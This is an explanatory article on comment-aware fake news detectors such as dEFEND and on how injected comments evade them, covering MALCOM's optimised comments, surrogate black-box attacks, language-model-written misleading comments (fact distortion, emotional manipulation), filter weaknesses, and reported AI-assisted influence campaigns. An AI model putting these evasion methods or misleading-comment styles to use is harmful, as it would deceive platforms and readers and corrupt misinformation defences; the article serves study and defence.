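# Filtering user comments to protect fake news detectors, and how the filters are evaded

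## Why do fake news detectors read comments, and what does that expose them to?

A fake news detector is a program that labels a news article as real or fake. Developers train it on articles whose truth fact-checkers have already judged, and it then estimates a label for articles it has not seen. Some detectors read only the headline and the text. Others, called comment-aware detectors, also read the comments users posted under the article on social media. The comments can make the label more accurate, but anyone with an account can post an injected comment, which is one intended to change the detector's label. Injected comments appear among genuine comments, which are all the comments not posted for that purpose, even if they are inaccurate or badly written.

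Two kinds of defence act on the comments. A comment filter discards suspicious comments before the detector classifies the article. Robust aggregation keeps the comments but combines them so that a limited number cannot decide the verdict. Both interfere with evidence the detector uses, so how much they reduce its accuracy depends on how useful that evidence is.

### What comments add to an article

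The author of a fake article writes to mislead, and the text may look like ordinary reporting, but readers sometimes know something it leaves out. *dEFEND* (Shu, Cui et al., 2019), which introduced the comment-aware detector of that name, describes a story claiming that the Obama administration had granted citizenship to 2,500 Iranians. One commenter replied that a president has no power to do this and that it would take an act of Congress. Under another fake story, about an insult that Mike Pence had supposedly aimed at Michelle Obama, a reader who had seen Pence on television that morning asked where he had said it. A detector can learn from both comments, even though the first refutes the story and the second only gives a reason to doubt it.

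Commenters also link to evidence, though a detector that reads only words may get little from a link. *MALCOM* (Le, Wang and Lee, 2020), the first study to attack fake news detectors through comments, removed links, hashtags and mentions from the comments before training.

The overall pattern of agreement and doubt in the comments is another signal, but a weak one. *Modeling and Measuring Expressed (Dis)belief in (Mis)information* used a text classifier to measure belief and disbelief in a large body of social media comments. Disbelief appeared in 12% of comments on true claims, 14% on mixed claims and 15% on false ones. Belief appeared in 26%, 21% and 20%, respectively. At those rates, an average of 1.5 out of ten comments would express disbelief under a false claim and 1.2 under a true one, so a single extra comment expressing disbelief would outweigh the difference.

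A detector can do better than counting doubters by also using the wording of comments. *Linguistic signals under misinformation and fact checking* analysed 2.6 million comments on 5,303 posts and found that the language of the comments varied significantly with the truth of the post. Detectors that read comments learn these patterns from labelled examples.

### How a detector turns comments into a verdict

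The work has four steps, and dEFEND is a convenient example.

1. The detector encodes the article, that is, it turns the text into vectors (lists of numbers). dEFEND reads each sentence with a recurrent network, which takes in one word at a time and carries a running memory. It gives some words more weight than others and produces one vector per sentence.
2. It encodes each comment in much the same way, as one vector per comment.
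3. It combines the comment vectors into a single vector.
4. It joins that vector to the one for the article, and a final layer converts the pair into a probability of real and a probability of fake.

The third step matters most for an attacker, and detectors handle it in different ways.

The simplest way to combine comments is to average them. One detector in Le and colleagues' experiments encodes each comment as a vector, using a convolutional network that picks up short runs of words, and then averages the vectors. With *T* comments, each has a weight of 1/*T*, however irrelevant it is, though an unusual enough vector can still shift the mean a lot.

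Recurrent detectors instead read the comments in order and update a memory after each one, and the final memory represents the whole discussion. Ruchansky, Seo and Liu introduced one such detector, CSI, in 2017. The full model also uses information about the users who take part, but Shu and colleagues and Le and colleagues both left that out of their tests, so their results apply to a reduced CSI. Recurrent networks tend to lose information about early items as a sequence grows, although the gated units in these detectors reduce the problem. An attacker's comments come after the existing ones, so reading in order may give them more influence, but Le and colleagues did not isolate that effect.

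Co-attention, the method in dEFEND, compares every comment with every sentence of the article. Let *S* hold the sentence vectors and *C* the comment vectors. The detector computes a table of affinities,

F = tanh(CᵀWS),

where *W* is a set of weights learned in training. Each entry of *F* scores how strongly one comment relates to one sentence. From these scores the detector derives a weight *a* for each comment, and the combined comment vector is the weighted sum

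ĉ = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + a_T c_T.

The weights are positive and add up to one, so whatever weight an injected comment gains, the other comments lose.

In the story about the Iranians, the detector gave a weight of 0.0160 to the comment on the president's powers, which refuted the story. It gave 0.0086 to a remark about graft and 0.0080 to an unrelated comment. The refutation ranked first, but it got only twice the weight of the unrelated comment, and the remark about graft got barely more than the unrelated one.

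Newer detectors still use co-attention, for instance the one in *EMIF* (2024). *Fake News Detection through Graph Comment Advanced Learning* (2020), which describes an earlier detector of the same type, argues that some commenters may belong to the "water navy", a term for paid posters, and that their comments should count for less. Co-attention probably doesn't achieve this by itself, because it scores how a comment relates to the article, and a paid poster can write relevant comments.

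### How much accuracy the comments buy

Shu and colleagues tested dEFEND on articles with labels from two fact-checking sites, PolitiFact (415 articles) and GossipCop (5,816, mostly about celebrities), together with comments from Twitter. They kept only articles with at least three comments, trained on a random 75% and tested on the rest, and averaged five such runs. HAN, which weights words and sentences much as dEFEND does, was the best of the models that read only the article.

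| Detector | What it reads | Accuracy, PolitiFact | Accuracy, GossipCop |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAN | article | 0.837 | 0.742 |
| HPA-BLSTM | comments | 0.846 | 0.753 |
| TCNN-URG | both | 0.712 | 0.736 |
| CSI, without user data | both | 0.827 | 0.772 |
| dEFEND | both | 0.904 | 0.808 |

dEFEND's lead over HAN is close to seven percentage points on both sets. On PolitiFact each test set held only about 104 articles, so the lead there amounts to about seven articles. The GossipCop result, with some 1,450 test articles, is firmer.

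Neither figure isolates what comments contribute, because HAN and dEFEND also differ in design. A better test compares dEFEND with a version that lacks its comment component. Shu and colleagues report that this version did worse on both datasets, but they show the loss only in a chart without printed values. Reading comments also does not guarantee better results, since TCNN-URG reads both articles and comments and did worse than HAN.

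Le and colleagues later trained their own copies of several detectors on GossipCop, using the first ten comments on each article. Their copy of dEFEND reached an accuracy of 0.76 and their averaging detector reached 0.74, so dEFEND's more elaborate method improved accuracy only slightly in that setting.

The second row of the table may matter most for security. A model given only the comments did slightly better than the best model given only the article. If comments provide that much of the evidence, anyone who controls some of them has a good deal of influence over the verdict.

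### What the attacker can and cannot do

Earlier attacks on fake news detectors mostly altered an article's title, text or source, which requires control over the publication. Le and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who cannot change the article but can comment on it. Thai Le, the lead author, said in Penn State's *Tricking fake news detectors with malicious user comments* that "random accounts on social media" would be enough. Comments also suit an attacker because readers tolerate slang and careless spelling in them, so an odd sentence stands out less than it would in a news article.

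The detector *f* takes an article *x* and its comments *C* and returns a label. The attacker adds comments to *C* so that *f* returns the label the attacker wants for the same article. In fake news promotion, that label is "real", and the aim is to keep a fake article from being flagged or taken down. In real news demotion, it is "fake", and a successful attack can get an accurate article removed and damage its publisher's reputation.

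Le and colleagues illustrate demotion with an article that *The Guardian* posted on Twitter on 4 June 2018. A recurrent detector correctly labelled it real. After they added one comment produced by their attack program, "he's a conservative from a few months ago", the detector labelled the article fake.

That comment doesn't dispute anything in the article, offer evidence or express doubt. A human reader would pass over it. It is a single example, chosen by the people who built the attack, so it doesn't show how often such attacks work. But it suggests that the detector was responding to associations between words and labels that it had learned in training, and that these can be very different from a person's reasons for distrusting a story. An attacker therefore doesn't need to write a convincing false refutation, because any harmless-looking sentence with the right associations may be enough.

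To find such a sentence, an attacker who has access to the detector's internal parameters can calculate which changes of wording push the verdict in the desired direction (a "white-box" attack). Outsiders rarely have that access, but they can train a surrogate, a detector of their own that stands in for the hidden one. They then write comments that fool the surrogate and post them in the hope that they fool the target too (a "black-box" attack). Le and colleagues used a recurrent surrogate, and in most cases the resulting comments also worked on five detectors that the attack program had not seen, including dEFEND and the reduced CSI.

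In their version of the black-box attack, the attacker cannot send the target any trial queries but can train the surrogate on the same data as the target. Le and colleagues justify the assumption of shared data by arguing that reliably labelled fake news is scarce and mostly public, so developers end up with overlapping collections. They also list this assumption as a limitation, because overlapping collections are not identical. A detector trained on a large private dataset would presumably be harder to imitate.

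### Where the two defences act

A comment filter sits before the third step of the detector. It deletes the comments it flags as suspicious and passes on the rest, so a deleted comment has no influence. Le and colleagues placed one there in a detector they had already trained. A filter is easy to add because the detector itself needs no change. However, an injected comment that the filter misses keeps its full influence, and a refutation deleted by mistake is lost.

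Robust aggregation acts within the third step. All the comments reach the detector, but the rule for combining them limits how far any few can move the result. In the weighted sum above, the rule constrains the weights *a*, the vectors *c*, or both. This defence doesn't need to identify the malicious comments, but it must assume that they are a minority of some size. It may also reduce the influence of a lone commenter who is right.

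Adversarial training, the main alternative to filtering, leaves the comments unchanged and trains the detector on examples that include injected comments and the correct article label.

### What platforms have said about comments

Meta has used comments as a sign of falsehood for years, though differently from the research detectors. Facebook's *How People Help Fight False News* (2018) lists the signals then used in the United States, including whether comments contained phrases expressing disbelief. Antonia Woodford, a product manager, says in the piece that "there are no clean signals about false news." A classifier combined the signals to estimate how likely a fact-checker was to rate a post false, and the estimate helped determine which posts went to fact-checkers.

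Later that year, Carden (2018) wrote in *Responding to The Guardian* that machine learning was the main way possible false news reached fact-checkers, and gave "No way this is real!" as an example of the comments it counted. Facebook announced in *Helping Fact-Checkers Identify False Claims Faster* (2019) that comments expressing disbelief would also help select posts for a panel of community reviewers.

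In all these accounts a person decides the rating, which makes the system less exposed than a detector whose output is final. But Meta's *How fact-checking works*, updated in April 2025, states that posts its technology predicts to be misinformation may appear lower in the feed before anyone reviews them. A burst of planted comments expressing disbelief could in principle push down an accurate article for a while, even if a fact-checker later cleared it. Promoting a false article looks harder, because if the classifier uses the number of disbelieving comments, as Carden wrote, adding friendly ones would not reduce that number. Le and colleagues tested research models, so their results do not show how Meta's classifier would respond to either attack.

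Meta's April 2025 page, still online in August 2026, lists comments expressing disbelief among the signals, but it describes only the process outside the United States. Within the United States, according to Meta's *Our approach to misinformation*, the company no longer works with fact-checking organisations and relies on Community Notes. Users write these explanatory notes, and a note appears only if contributors who normally disagree with each other find it helpful. The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide vote in the United States since the change, as Mantzarlis (2026) notes in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*. Neither Meta page makes clear whether disbelieving comments still affect how posts are ranked for American users.

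Meta may stop using fact-checkers abroad too. In September 2026 it began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries and said it hoped the notes would end the need for fact-checkers. The Buenos Aires Times reported in *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* that Meta gave no date for this and that fact-checking would continue unchanged during the test.

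## How far can injected comments move an unprotected detector?

Most of the direct evidence comes from two studies. Le and colleagues built MALCOM, a program that learns to write comments that fool a particular detector. In *CogniDir*, Tong, Gong and colleagues (2025) had ordinary language models write misleading comments without consulting a detector. Both attacks changed many verdicts, but the most striking number in each paper probably overstates the comments' effect.

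### How MALCOM writes a comment

MALCOM's generator takes an article and random numbers and writes a comment one word at a time. Le and colleagues first trained it to reproduce real comments, then kept that objective and added three more, all with equal weight.

One of these concerns style. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated comments from real ones, and the generator learns to make that harder, which discourages misspellings and stilted phrasing. Another concerns relevance and penalises the generator if its comments differ too much from the articles' titles. Le and colleagues used titles instead of full texts partly because earlier research had found that people rely more on headlines than on content when commenting.

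The remaining objective trains the generator to write comments that, when attached to an article, move a detector's output towards the label the attacker wants. This detector is the target in a white-box attack and the surrogate in a black-box attack.

The trained program can write many comments on one article because the random numbers vary, and Le and colleagues kept the comment closest in topic to the title. For an article headed "why hollywood won't cast renee zellweger anymore", they show the comment "why do we need to ruin this season". Like the comment on the *Guardian* article, it doesn't say whether the article is true.

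Le and colleagues also removed some of MALCOM's objectives to see what each contributed. In a white-box attack on GossipCop, the full program succeeded 98.1% of the time. Without the attack objective, the rate was 43.4%, close to the 41.6% in the paper's baseline row. Fluent, relevant comments therefore had little effect on this detector unless MALCOM had also optimised them against it. Without the style and relevance objectives, the rate was 98.6%, so those two did not help against an unprotected detector, though they matter when a filter or a moderator screens the comments.

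### The articles and the detectors

Le and colleagues cleaned GossipCop, a celebrity news collection that Shu and colleagues also used, and kept only short comments in English. The cleaned collection had 4,792 articles (1,894 of them fake) and 116,308 Twitter comments, or about 24 per article.

PHEME covers nine breaking news events and has 5,476 items with 52,612 comments, about ten per item. It contains no article texts, so the detectors use titles instead. Le and colleagues describe the items as rumours and non-rumours but list them as fake and real in their table. Since a rumour can turn out to be true, PHEME may be a looser test of fake news detection than GossipCop.

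They trained on nine tenths of each collection and tested on the rest, roughly 480 articles from GossipCop and 550 from PHEME. The targets were five detectors:

- a recurrent detector that reads the comments in order
- a convolutional detector that encodes each comment separately and averages the results
- TextCNN, which averages the comments first and then applies a convolutional network
- the reduced CSI, which reads only the comments
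- dEFEND, which uses co-attention

All five detectors were fairly weak before any attack, with accuracies between 0.61 and 0.78. A program that always answered "real" would score about 0.60 on GossipCop and 0.64 on PHEME, because those are the shares of real items in each dataset. The reduced CSI scored 0.65 on GossipCop but 0.61 on PHEME, which is slightly worse than always answering "real". We can learn little about attacks on more accurate detectors from an attack on one this weak. dEFEND is a better guide because it scored 0.76 on GossipCop and 0.78 on PHEME.

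### What the 94% counts

According to the abstract, MALCOM succeeds about 94% of the time when the attacker wants the detector to label an article "real". The meaning of that figure depends on which articles it covers.

Le and colleagues define attack success rate as how often the detector outputs the attacker's label, among articles it would otherwise have classified correctly. The rate would normally be the share of those articles whose verdict the attack changes. Read literally, their definition also counts as successes real articles that the detector had already labelled real.

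The paper's results table has an unexplained row named "BASELINE". It may show how often the detectors output "real" with no injected comment, or with an arbitrary one. The first reading fits the numbers reasonably well, since most of the articles are real and the baseline rates are around one half. Either way, it is the row to compare the attacks with.

The table below gives success rates in percent. "Human" means real comments that Le and colleagues retrieved from related training articles carrying the label the attacker wanted.

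| Detector | GossipCop: baseline | Human | MALCOM | PHEME: baseline | Human | MALCOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (white-box) | 41.6 | 49.7 | 98.1 | 53.3 | 78.4 | 96.6 |
| Recurrent (black-box) | 50.9 | 68.9 | 96.3 | 51.4 | 78.3 | 89.3 |
| Convolutional | 49.9 | 68.8 | 94.1 | 49.8 | 76.6 | 89.3 |
| CSI, reduced | 51.6 | 67.0 | 91.1 | 60.6 | 82.1 | 88.8 |
| TextCNN | 54.8 | 77.4 | 87.6 | 53.7 | 71.6 | 88.9 |
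| dEFEND | 65.2 | 80.2 | 91.2 | 54.3 | 64.4 | 76.0 |

For dEFEND on GossipCop, MALCOM's 91.2% is 26 percentage points above the baseline. Retrieved human comments alone beat the baseline by 15 points, so optimising the comments added 11. The gain was much larger in the white-box attack on the recurrent detector, where MALCOM beat human comments by 48 points. Against the five black-box targets, MALCOM averaged 92% on GossipCop and 86% on PHEME, compared with a baseline of about 54% on both.

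The effect is still large. If the baseline is the share of articles that dEFEND already labelled real, 34.8% of the GossipCop articles were left for the attack to change, and MALCOM changed about three quarters of them (26 percentage points). The same calculation for dEFEND on PHEME gives a little under half. These estimates are rough because the baseline is a guess, but they are probably closer than 94% to what an attacker would achieve.

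Small differences in the table deserve little weight because the results seem to vary considerably from one trained copy of a detector to another, even though Le and colleagues averaged three runs. Two rows appear to show separately trained copies of the same recurrent detector. On GossipCop, their baselines differ by 9 points and their results with retrieved human comments by 19, although neither the baseline nor the retrieved comments should depend on which copy guided MALCOM.

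All these figures are for fake news promotion. For real news demotion, Le and colleagues report that white-box attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on GossipCop and 95% on PHEME, and the 93.5% in the abstract matches the average of the two. They give no baseline for demotion and no separate results for the black-box detectors, so there is less evidence on demotion.

### When other people have already commented

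The results in the table come from articles that had no comments yet, so there were no genuine comments to outweigh the injected ones. Le and colleagues call this the most optimistic scenario for an attacker.

A further experiment on GossipCop gave the detector up to 20 existing comments and varied the attack ratio, the number of injected comments divided by the number of genuine ones. MALCOM's success rate stayed at 80% or higher even when injected comments were in the minority, at a ratio of 40% (for instance, four injected comments beside ten genuine ones). The next best method, which adds a fixed group of words to an existing comment, needed as many injected comments as genuine ones to do as well. But this was a white-box attack on the recurrent detector, whose baseline was 41.6%.

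In the black-box version, the results depended more on the ratio. Above 40%, MALCOM did better as the number of existing comments grew. At a fixed ratio, more existing comments also mean more injected ones, so this result doesn't show that busy discussions are easier to attack.

If the ratio of injected to existing comments is what matters, an attack needs far fewer comments early in a discussion. Eight would be enough for an article with 20 comments, but an article with 1,000 would need 400. Le and colleagues did not test discussions of that size. Their attack looks most practical in the first minutes or hours after publication, which is also when a platform would most want a verdict.

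### Misleading comments from ordinary language models

MALCOM needs a detector to train against, either the target or a surrogate. Tong and colleagues, who revised their paper in 2026, tested an attacker without one. They used three language models, from the Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families, to write comments of three kinds:

- Fact distortion adds invented details. Under a health bureau's accurate report of no new respiratory cases, the example comment claims that a hospital had recorded 47.
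- Logical confusion draws a bad inference from the article. The example asks why people should still wear masks if there are no cases.
- Emotional manipulation uses fear and personal stories, in this case a friend at the hospital who says that officials are hiding deaths.

Unlike MALCOM's comments, these could also mislead a human reader. Two graduate-level annotators checked whether 540 of them were relevant, naturally worded and of the intended type, and accepted 90.6%.

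Tong and colleagues then tested several detectors on two Chinese datasets, Weibo16 and Weibo20, and one English dataset, RumourEval-19, both with the original comments and with a mixture of the three kinds of attack. They scored the detectors by macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the labels "real" and "fake". The F1 score for a label combines precision, the share of articles given the label that were labeled correctly, with recall, the share of articles that should have the label that were given it. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores a little under 0.5 on these test sets.

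| Detector | Weibo16, before → after | Weibo20, before → after | RumourEval-19, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| dEFEND | 0.902 → 0.727 | 0.884 → 0.557 | 0.648 → 0.407 |
| Dual-CAN | 0.895 → 0.366 | 0.872 → 0.436 | 0.628 → 0.377 |
| GenFEND | 0.915 → 0.578 | 0.892 → 0.640 | 0.662 → 0.456 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.831 → 0.282 | 0.823 → 0.367 | 0.553 → 0.343 |

dEFEND and Dual-CAN both use co-attention and started at almost the same level on Weibo16, but Dual-CAN lost about three times as much. Co-attention evidently doesn't determine by itself how vulnerable a detector is. GenFEND supplements users' comments with comments written by a language model, and it lost between 0.21 and 0.34.

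The largest drop was in the score of Qwen2.5-32B, a general language model that Tong and colleagues used without training it for the task. It scored 0.282 on Weibo16, far below what coin tossing would score. A program that called all 182 test articles fake would score 0.278, so the comments may have led the model to label nearly every article fake, though the paper doesn't report which errors it made.

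That result is also fragile. The main experiment let the model choose its words with a small amount of randomness. When Tong and colleagues removed the randomness and changed nothing else, the model's score on Weibo16 fell from 0.805 to 0.495, a drop of 0.31 rather than 0.55. They say their overall conclusions are stable across the two settings, which is fair for the averages but not for this model on Weibo16. Qwen2.5-32B also dates from 2024 and is well behind the best models of 2026, which may respond to such comments quite differently.

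The attack worked in both directions. Tong and colleagues counted only articles that GenFEND classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, so real articles that were already labelled real do not inflate the success rate.

| Test set | Real articles turned "fake" | Fake articles turned "real" |
|---|---|---|
| Weibo16 | 36.4% | 47.9% |
| Weibo20 | 39.0% | 31.6% |
| RumourEval-19 | 54.5% | 50.0% |

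Neither direction was consistently easier. The exact percentages are uncertain because the test sets have only 182, 296 and 55 articles. RumourEval-19 includes only 16 fake articles, so a single one changes the last figure by six points or more. The overall drop is more reliable, since GenFEND's score under attack on Weibo16 averaged 0.577 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.025.

Tong and colleagues also leave unclear how many genuine comments the detectors received during the attack. They define the attack as adding comments to the genuine ones, but they describe the test set for each kind of attack as consisting only of that kind. Without a clear count, there is no attack ratio to compare with MALCOM's 40%.

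In a separate experiment on their own detector, before they trained it to resist attacks, the average attack success rate rose from 14.5% with no injected comments to 28.7% with three. The rate with no injected comments should be zero, because there is no attack to turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. The paper doesn't explain the 14.5%, which might reflect ordinary errors or some other change between the two sets of inputs. If the same error is present at every level, three comments added about 14 points, or half of the 28.7%.

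Among the kinds of comment, emotional manipulation had the highest average success rate, at 28.3%, followed by logical confusion at 24.1% and fact distortion at 20.6%. This order is plausible, but the same doubt applies, because the unexplained part of these rates may be larger than the differences between them.

### Comment campaigns outside the laboratory

People already post machine-written comments under news stories. OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* (2025) describes the clearest case, which involved accounts that the company banned and linked to a marketing firm in the Philippines. The operators used ChatGPT to write comments, typically of up to ten words, that praised President Marcos or criticised Vice-President Duterte. They posted at least thousands of comments across Facebook and TikTok, and those on Facebook appeared under news reports by mainstream outlets, including ABS-CBN.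 Most of the comments that OpenAI found had no likes, replies or shares, and none had ten or more.

Other campaigns came close to this pattern. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that an operation run from Iran had placed almost 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists. After the articles appeared, the operators generated comments that posed as public reactions, according to Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media*. Moise (2026), in *ChatGPT, folosit într-o campanie de propagandă iraniană*, adds that the comments seem to have attracted little interaction.

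Dagens' *ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian network used to fuel covert influence campaign* describes a Russian case in which an operator gave ChatGPT an article accusing Germany of building an influence network in Moldova and asked for comments on it. Several of the comments later appeared on Telegram. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes short comments posted on X alongside links to genuine news stories. In a separate campaign in the same report, one user called the accounts they operated a "water army", much like the "water navy" of paid posters that worried detector designers in 2020.

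Running many accounts is also becoming easier. US officials and security researchers said AI agents had opened networks of fake accounts and posted from them with little human involvement, according to The Indian Express' *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns*. The operators used freely available Chinese models, so a company that monitors only its own chatbot would not see such a campaign.

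None of these reports describes an attempt to change a fake news detector's verdict. The operators were trying to influence people, or at least to fill the places where people would look. Le et al. and Tong et al. attacked only research models. Outsiders might find an attack on a deployed detector hard to notice, because they can see the comments but usually not the detector's score.

The low engagement in these campaigns suggests that few people were persuaded, but a detector may still take as input comments that nobody has liked or answered. Comments like those in the Philippine campaign could therefore affect a comment-aware detector even if the people who posted them had never heard of one.

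## How does a filter pick out suspicious comments, and what has it stopped?

A comment filter scores each comment and deletes those whose score crosses a threshold. The score may depend on the comment's wording, signs that a program wrote it, or the behaviour of the account that posted it. The removal rate is the share of injected comments the filter deletes, and the false removal rate is the share of genuine comments it deletes. Both rates are needed to judge a filter, because one that deleted every comment would have a perfect removal rate.

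The most direct test is in the MALCOM paper, where Le and colleagues checked whether spelling and relevance would give injected comments away.

### Spelling and relevance

Le and colleagues' filter deletes any comment that fails either of two tests. They chose these tests because neither assumes a particular method of attack.

The spelling test relies on ScRNN, a recurrent network that Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton applied to deliberate misspellings in 2019. ScRNN uses a word's first letter, last letter and the unordered letters in between to predict which word the writer meant, so it can recognise "gerat" as "great". The filter deletes a comment with more than one suspicious word, so a single typo isn't enough to get a comment deleted.

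The relevance test uses a topic model called latent Dirichlet allocation. The model groups words that tend to occur together in a collection of texts into topics, and describes any text by its mix of those topics. The filter compares the comment's mix with the article's by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical mixes and 0 for mixes with nothing in common. A comment fails if its similarity to the article is more than 0.05 below that of the article's own title.

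Suppose a model has only three topics and gives an article about an actress the mix in the top row (all the numbers are invented).

| Text | Film | Politics | Health | Similarity to article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The article | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Its title | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| "her last film was awful" | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| "I don't believe this" | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
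| "the senator should resign" | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

With a threshold of 0.94, the filter keeps the comment about the film and deletes the one about the senator. It also deletes "I don't believe this", although the disbelief might have helped a detector. None of the words in that comment belongs to a topic, so the model divides it evenly among all three topics.

The formula printed in the paper defines the relevance score as one minus the cosine similarity, which measures distance, but the paper then says that a larger score means a more relevant comment. Taken literally, the formula gives the title a score of 0.01, the film comment 0.04 and the senator comment 0.74. A filter that deleted low-scoring comments would then keep the senator comment and delete only comments that match the article much more closely than the title does. The formula is probably a misprint, because the paper's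 results make sense only if higher scores mean greater relevance.

Two smaller details affect how strict the test is. Le and colleagues say they averaged the score over models with different numbers of topics, but their formula shows a sum, and a margin of 0.05 is much tighter on a sum than on an average. On PHEME, they also used titles in place of article texts. A title compared with itself has a similarity of 1, which would put the threshold at 0.95. MALCOM's comments averaged only 0.81 on PHEME, so many of them should have failed. The paper doesn't explain how the threshold worked there.

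### What the two tests stopped

Le and colleagues tested the filter against MALCOM and three older attacks that edit an existing comment. The paper shows how each of these three changes "her dad gave her a great smile", a real comment retrieved from another article. HotFlip replaces an influential word with a similar one, here "gave" with "got". TextBugger damages a word, for instance by splitting "gave" into "ga ve". The third attack adds a universal trigger, a fixed phrase that works on many texts, here "edit season edit" at the start of the comment.

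The table gives each attack's average relevance score before filtering, along with what the paper's text reports about its success afterwards.

| Attack | Relevance, GossipCop | Relevance, PHEME | Attack success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 0.565 | 0.530 | fell by around 66% |
| TextBugger | 0.561 | 0.528 | fell by around 68% |
| Universal trigger | 0.725 | 0.595 | no figure in the text |
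| MALCOM without style and relevance objectives | 0.659 | 0.732 | fell to "0.64%" |
| MALCOM | 0.730 | 0.812 | highest of all, no figure in the text |

The filter clearly weakened HotFlip and TextBugger. Both had low relevance scores, and the spelling test can also detect TextBugger's broken words. HotFlip's substitute in the example is an ordinary word, so the relevance test probably mattered more against HotFlip.

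The size of the fall in the two attacks' success rates is harder to determine. In the white-box attack on GossipCop, HotFlip succeeded 80.3% of the time without the filter. A fall of 66 percentage points would leave 14%, and a proportional fall of 66% would leave 27%. Both are below the baseline of 41.6%. If that baseline is the rate with no attack, deleting every injected comment should bring the success rate down to 41.6% and no lower. Le and colleagues may have counted an attack as failed whenever the filter deleted its comment. In that case, the falls measure how many comments the filter removed more than how many verdicts it protected.

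The "0.64%" is almost certainly a misprint for 64%. The paper's tables print success rates as fractions, such as 0.986, under a heading with a percent sign, and writing 64% the same way would give "0.64%". A true value below 1% would mean that the filter stopped nearly all of these comments. That is unlikely on GossipCop, where they scored higher for relevance than retrieved human comments did (0.659 against 0.585). *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Le's doctoral thesis (2022), repeats the figure unchanged.

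If the 64% figure is right, the filter cut the success rate of a MALCOM trained only to reproduce comments and fool the detector by roughly a third. The full program did better. Its co-author Dongwon Lee said in Defense One's *Meet the AI That’s Defeating Automated Fact Checkers* (2020) that, of all the attacks compared, MALCOM had its comments removed least often. The filter removed comments written by people even more often, since the spelling test alone discarded about a third of those retrieved for the experiment.

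That last result makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the older attacks. HotFlip, TextBugger and the universal trigger all started from retrieved comments, many of which would have failed the filter even before editing. An attacker who began with a well-spelled, relevant comment might have done much better. MALCOM also had an advantage, because Le and colleagues chose among its candidate comments using the filter's own relevance function. So the experiment shows that the filter catches careless edits but is much less effective against a program designed with such a filter in mind.

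### Classifiers that look for machine-written text

A platform that knows which program is generating malicious comments can train a classifier to recognise that program's writing. Le and colleagues tried this with MALCOM. They described each comment by 91 features using LIWC, a dictionary that sorts words into psychological and grammatical categories. They then trained a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, to separate MALCOM's comments from retrieved human ones. Its accuracy was 0.68 ± 0.1, while guessing would presumably score about 0.5.

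They infer from this that the classifier would delete around 70% of MALCOM's comments and 30% of the human ones. An accuracy of 0.68 doesn't determine those two rates. A classifier that deleted 50% of the machine-written comments and 14% of the human ones would have the same accuracy on a balanced test, and would suit a platform reluctant to delete real opinions. The 70% and 30% estimates hold only if the classifier makes both kinds of error about equally often.

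Suppose an article has ten injected and ten genuine comments. By Le and colleagues' figures, the filter would leave three injected and seven genuine ones, reducing the attack ratio from 100% to 43%. They round this to 40% and conclude from their earlier experiment that MALCOM would still succeed up to about 80% of the time. They call this the most optimistic scenario for the defender, because the classifier has trained on the output of the same program it has to detect.

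Koren, Underwood and colleagues report a far better result. Their 2024 conference abstract, *Evaluating the Robustness of Fake News Detectors to Adversarial Attacks*, states that synthetic comments "can be identified with 99% accuracy", but does not describe the classifier, the comments it was tested on or the balance between machine and human text. *Adversarial Analysis of Fake News Detectors*, which appears to describe an earlier stage of the same project, also reports that MALCOM's comments are recognisable as computer-generated, but gives no figure. The later journal article, *Evaluating the robustness of fake news detectors to adversarial attacks* (2025), may explain the basis for the 99% figure and is worth checking before relying on it.

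Several differences could explain the gap. LIWC reduces a comment to counts of word categories, and most of those counts are zero in a ten-word comment. A neural classifier that reads the words themselves could learn which words MALCOM uses most, and Le and colleagues say that MALCOM uses a less diverse set of words than people do. The choice of human comments also matters, because Le and colleagues used comments retrieved from related articles, which are harder to distinguish from MALCOM's by topic than a random sample would be. And if only 1% of the test comments were synthetic, a program that labelled every comment human would reach 99%. I expect a good classifier to beat 0.68 on MALCOM, but neither figure shows how well it would detect comments from a program it wasn't trained on.

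Short comments are hard for any such classifier because each word carries only a little evidence about who wrote it. If the words contributed independently, the gap between human and machine scores, measured in standard deviations, would grow with the square root of the length. A classifier that separates 400-word texts by four standard deviations would be right about 98% of the time. On 16-word comments, the gap would shrink to 0.8 standard deviations, and it would be right about 66% of the time. This is only a rough guide, since real words aren't independent, but the comments Le and colleagues kept were short, with lengths from 5 to 20.

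A classifier trained to detect MALCOM's comments won't necessarily recognise those written by newer language models, such as the general-purpose ones Tong and colleagues used in their experiments. Models also change every few months, so a platform would have to keep collecting new examples and retraining the classifier.

Even a perfect classifier of machine-written text would make mistakes as a comment filter. It could flag a genuine comment from someone who used a chatbot to translate or tidy up an honest opinion. It would also miss the attack by Koren and colleagues, which injects comments that people wrote under other articles.

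### Human reviewers

Le and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise MALCOM's comments. They recruited over 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and showed them comments for 187 PHEME articles that MALCOM had not seen in training. They accepted only workers with a 95% approval rating and discarded answers given in under 30 seconds.

| Task | Correct | Responses | p-value |
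|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a machine-written comment | 60.9% | 46 | 0.068 |
| Recognise a human-written comment | 58.2% | 56 | 0.111 |
| Pick the machine-written comment from a pair | 54.2% | 120 | 0.181 |

The p-value is the probability of doing at least this well by guessing. All three p-values are above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and Le and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of comment are very hard to tell apart.

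The test was too small to support much of a conclusion. In the top row, 28 of 46 answers were correct, which is compatible with a true accuracy from about 46% to 74%. That range includes both guessing and doing better than the random forest. One more correct answer would have lowered the p-value to about 0.035. If people can recognise 61% of these comments, a study would need around 125 responses to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

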